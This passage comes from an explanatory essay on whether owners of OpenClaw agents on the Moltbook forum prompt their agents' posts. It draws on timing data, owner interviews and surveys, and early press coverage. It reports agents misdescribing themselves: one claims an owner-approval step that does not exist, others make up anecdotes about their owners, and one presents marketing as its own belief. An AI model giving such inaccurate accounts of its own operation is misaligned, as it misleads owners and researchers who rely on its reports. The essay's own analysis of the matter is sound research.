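Moltbook's server logs would also show visits that left no public trace. If an assistant posts at one visit in ten, the CoV is about 0.95 for the gaps between its posts but close to zero for the gaps between its visits. Researchers could then look for posts made outside the usual schedule by assistants that hadn't downloaded the forum checklist just beforehand. Those posts would be good candidates for human prompting, though some would come from other scheduled jobs.

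The logs might also help identify the software. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the timing of requests from several web agents. Claude's requests were fast and consistent across repeated trials, Gemini's were slow but even, and ChatGPT's had the most variable gaps. The paper attributes such differences more to the design of the agent system than to the underlying type of agent. Timing could therefore help separate assistants from simple scripts, but uneven timing can also be a property of the program itself.

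We would need records from the owner's gateway to find out whether a person was involved. A session transcript can show whether a run began with a heartbeat, a scheduled job or a message from the owner. Researchers would have to recognise the heartbeat prompt by its wording, because OpenClaw enters it as a user message. A few hundred volunteers could share the start time and trigger of each run without revealing any conversations. Matching these records with public posts would provide the known cases that Li lacked and show how often a high CoV goes with prompting.

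Even that would miss the baker's remark, because a heartbeat started the run that produced the post. To find the remark, researchers would have to read the earlier conversation, which many owners would refuse to share.

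## What do owners say they did?

Researchers can't tell from posting times what an owner typed in a private chat, but they can ask the owner. In the summer of 2026, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners of Moltbook agents and surveyed 53. They mainly wanted to find out why some agents kept producing varied writing while most became repetitive, rather than who starts a post, and they chose the owners accordingly.

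### Who answered

The researchers gave each of the 30,076 regularly active accounts two weekly scores. The first measured the variety of its own writing. The second, distinctiveness, measured how far its posts and comments were from the most similar texts by other agents. An agent that wrote only about slugs would score high on distinctiveness but low on variety.

Agents had much less variety than people. Agents followed for eight weeks had an average weekly variety score of 0.49, compared with 0.79 for Reddit users. An agent's score also tended to fall by about 0.013 a week over its first four weeks.

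For the interviews, the researchers listed 50 agents that ranked high on both scores and 50 more typical ones, then looked for their owners through X and public contact details. All 11 owners who took part were men, and eight had a technical background. The researchers had told some owners that their agents stood out, which may have encouraged them to talk about originality.

The survey went to 285 owners whose agents were in the more distinctive half, and 53 gave valid answers. The results therefore describe enthusiasts whose agents lasted, and some owners were recalling decisions they had made months earlier.

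Other studies of OpenClaw users contain little about forums. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) draws on users' posts about delegating work to the program. At least two of the posts it quotes mention a product called Run Lobster and read like advertisements. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students spent about half an hour on five assigned tasks with OpenClaw, using invented documents on the researchers' machine. They did not have their own agents to configure or leave running.

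### What owners gave their agents

All 11 interviewees had set up their agents themselves and supplied some guidance or material. Lai and colleagues identify them by letter.

| Owner | What he supplied or set up | What he wanted from it |
|---|---|---|
| A | A focus on food affordability, which came out of volunteer work | An agent that stood out, and some karma |
| C | Theology, sects, an invented religion and slug biology | To see what would develop from a few starting ideas |
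| E | Long conversations about books, culture and personal subjects | An original thought, or "something weird" |
| F | Cybersecurity and brand protection, in a fairly playful project | Consistency, and perhaps a brand ambassador |
| I | A theory of people's worldviews from his professional work | A way to interpret other agents' discussions |
| J | A strategy for promoting his platform | Karma and reach, without spam flags |
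| K | A link to his investment-analysis system | Angles he hadn't already considered |

E said he had given his agent "a library card" rather than a narrow task, because a task would eventually become the agent's only interest. C advised other owners to give their agents something that isn't about AI, because otherwise, he said, the agents end up writing about agents for other agents.

In the survey, 52.8% of owners had supplied material of their own, 45.3% had given the agent a persona, and 71.7% had done at least one of these. The survey listed ten ways of shaping an agent, and about 85% of owners had used three or more.

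Material like this can affect a post long after the owner supplied it. Suppose C adds notes on slugs in February, and in April his agent compares a quarrel on the forum to slugs competing for a damp wall. C did nothing that day, but the agent probably wouldn't have made the comparison without his notes. C was in fact surprised by themes he had never explicitly given the agent. They could have come from the model or from other agents' posts, and we can't tell which from his surprise.

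The interviews also help explain why *Form Without Function* found so little overlap between agents' profiles and their owners' X profiles. Comparing profiles would miss most of what these owners say they contributed, because a man's volunteer work or his reading on slugs may well not appear on his X profile.

### How individual posts came about

The interviewers asked each owner to describe the last few times their agent had posted and what the owner was doing at the time. This is close to the question we most need answered, but the paper reports few of the replies.

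The clearest case is H, who works in construction and business leadership. He says his agent posted and replied automatically every three hours, and that he didn't approve anything first. If that is right, nobody prompted most of its posts.

K had handed the checking to software. According to his agent, fixed rules in the code reject any draft that contains a stock ticker, an exclamation mark or a trading idea, and most drafts never appear. K therefore strongly influences what gets published without sending a message or reading a draft. E tried to stay out of it altogether. He said he gave the agent a social network to see what it wanted when he wasn't involved.

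None of the interview extracts in the paper describes an owner dictating a post. An owner who had dictated one might not volunteer that to researchers who admired the agent's originality, so this isn't strong evidence that it didn't happen. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that Moltbook doesn't record whether an owner drafted or edited a post.

Their survey included questions about how much of the agent's activity the owner had personally reviewed and whether the agent started topics without instruction. The answers could have helped estimate the share of posts that owners prompted, but the paper doesn't include them, so there is still no figure.

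Even an honest owner can be wrong about what their agent did. One OpenClaw user quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* complained that when a model returned nothing, the program switched to the next model in the list without reporting an error. An owner who didn't notice the switch might name the wrong model as the writer of a post.

### What owners changed, and how often

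Fifty of the 53 survey respondents said they had changed their agent's setup during the month they were asked about, and about two thirds said they made changes at least weekly.

Lai and colleagues then compared owners whose agents were above the midpoint for variety with owners whose agents were below it. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were really the same.

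| What owners reported | More varied agents (35 owners) | Less varied agents (18 owners) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the agent partly by its originality | 68.6% | 38.9% | 0.046 |
| Changed the setup at all | 94.3% | 94.4% | Not given |
| Made changes at least weekly | 68.6% | 61.1% | 0.76 |
| Last changed model settings, tools or information sources* | 39.4% | 5.9% | 0.018 |
| Last changed stored context, memory or reflection* | 18.2% | 47.1% | 0.047 |

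*Among the 50 owners who had made a change.

The two groups of owners stepped in about equally often but differed in how much they valued originality. Owners of the more varied agents tended to adjust what their agents drew on or worked with, while the other owners more often adjusted what their agents remembered.

The interviews fit this pattern. A noticed that his agent was "always responding to the same stuff", so he widened its subject from food prices to finance and financial technology. C said that if his agent became generic, he would probably change the starting material rather than individual posts. Owners of less varied agents noticed repetition too. H described a period when his agent gave identical replies to different posts. J wondered whether his had become too narrow, but said he didn't much care what it wrote as long as it earned karma.

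So an owner can influence a post through a reading list or a change of subject, without ordering the agent to post. This is the study's most useful result for explaining Moltbook, and I think the interviews support it better than the survey.

The survey percentages come from very small groups. The 39.4% is 13 owners and the 5.9% is one owner. With about 30 questionnaire items to compare, a few differences of this size would turn up by chance.

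The result on frequency is weaker still. The survey found no clear difference in weekly changes, but one group had only 18 owners, and by a rough calculation the true gap could be anywhere from 20 percentage points one way to 35 the other. The survey also counted changes meant to affect the agent's behaviour, which may leave out a message such as "go and post about this". It therefore can't show whether material matters more than nudges.

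The dates are also a problem. The researchers measured variety up to 15 June, but asked owners in August and September about the 30 days before the agent's latest activity. If an agent was still posting in August, the changes its owner reported may have come after the posts the researchers scored. If the researchers took the latest activity from their own records, owners had to remember a month that had ended at least two months earlier.

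Of the 50 owners who answered, 34 said reactions from other agents had influenced their own agent quite a bit or a great deal. They were judging this from the outside, but their answers suggest that an owner's material competes with whatever the agent reads on the forum.

### What the agents said about their owners

Six interviewees passed four written questions to their agents and returned the answers unedited. One question was about how the agent's human shaped its posts and what the agent decided for itself.

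According to most of the answers, the agents had a good deal of freedom. E's agent wrote that E had given it firm limits and a character based on the work of the psychologist Jordan Peterson, but neither reviewed its posts nor suggested topics. I's agent described receiving "a direction and a lens, not a script". J's agent wrote that J set the strategy and it chose the words. It then presented the marketing message as its own conviction, and claimed that J had "hired" it because it believed in the message.

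H's agent, by contrast, wrote that it could not post replies without H's approval, and that this approval made its agency possible. H told the researchers that there was no approval step.

An agent answers from the text in its context, and H's agent reported that its persona file gave H the final decision. It probably made the mistake by treating that principle as a working procedure. It could have looked for the procedure in the software, but the question didn't require it to.

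The other answers have the same weakness, even where nobody corrected them. Lai and colleagues caution that the answers show how owners configured their agents to describe the relationship. If an owner writes "you are independent" in a persona file, the agent will probably report that it is independent. K's agent gave a more useful answer because it described rules in the code, which somebody could check. It also admitted that it never saw the private briefing from which K selected its material, so it couldn't know what he had left out.

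Agents' public stories about their owners are no more reliable. *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) quotes an owner whose agent had posted about a conversation they never had. The owner guessed that 90% of the anecdotes on the site were untrue, though he based this only on his own agent. *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes an agent that claimed it used to spend weeks debating software architecture, although agents of its kind had existed for only a few weeks.

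Some of the agents' stories check out. An agent called Emma described something that had happened the year before. Scott Alexander doubted this because the software was so new, but Astral Codex Ten cites a Reddit comment from eight months earlier in which the owner told the story and called the assistant Emma. Alexander couldn't tell whether the agent had some record of the event or the owner had suggested the post.

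### What people said in early 2026

Early press accounts disagreed about how much owners did. CNBC reported on 2 February that humans appeared to be explicitly directing each post and comment. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review, where Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agent systems, said that nothing happens "without explicit human direction".

Greyling's statement is reasonable if "direction" includes creating the account and writing the instructions, which are among the examples the article gives. CNBC's version is much stronger and is wrong as a general description, because an agent on a heartbeat could visit and post without a new message. H's agent did so every three hours.

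Schlicht, who ran the site, described nearly the reverse. Baxter's *There’s a new ‘Reddit for AIs’, with no humans allowed* quotes him as saying that bots would work for their owners but live a "parallel life" in which they vent to each other. He spoke similarly of his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, telling NBC News, "I have no idea what he's doing" (quoted in Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts*).

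Schlicht had an obvious interest in making the agents sound independent. According to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*, he wanted his agent to have a purpose beyond email and to-do lists, and told it to create a social network for bots. His remark to NBC is good evidence that he wasn't watching closely, but not that the agent had chosen its own project.

A Reddit user whom Baxter quotes took the most sceptical position, saying that men told their bots to post plans for world domination, then shared the results on X as if they were shocked. Some owners surely did this, but the user gave no count and didn't claim to have done it.

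First-hand accounts are more informative, but few exist. Alexander's agent related its comment to the files it was debugging for him, but it was on Moltbook because he had asked it to take part. Wired's Reece Rogers joined the forum and posted without an agent, by copying the commands in Moltbook's instructions.

The owner behind the blog post *OpenClaw on Moltbook* gave the agent long instructions. They told it to look for useful information and improve itself, and never to reveal details of the owner's systems or run code that other agents suggested. On 31 January the agent read 58 items in 47 minutes and reduced them to nine findings, three of which the owner could act on immediately. The agent chose the findings, but the owner had decided in advance what kind it should bring back.

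The best-known claim of unprompted behaviour concerns Crustafarianism, a religion founded by an agent on Moltbook. The agent's owner, who goes by rk, said it had happened "while I slept" and later called it "self organizing". Alexander was inclined to believe that an agent had started the religion, but suspected that a person had helped keep it going, since most religions on Moltbook faded quickly.

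The timing could be partly checked. The earliest Crustafarian post that Li found went up at 20:40 UTC, shortly after midday in California and before dawn in East Asia. If that was the founding post, rk's time zone would show whether the claim is plausible. Even if rk was asleep then, rk could have suggested a lobster religion before going to bed.
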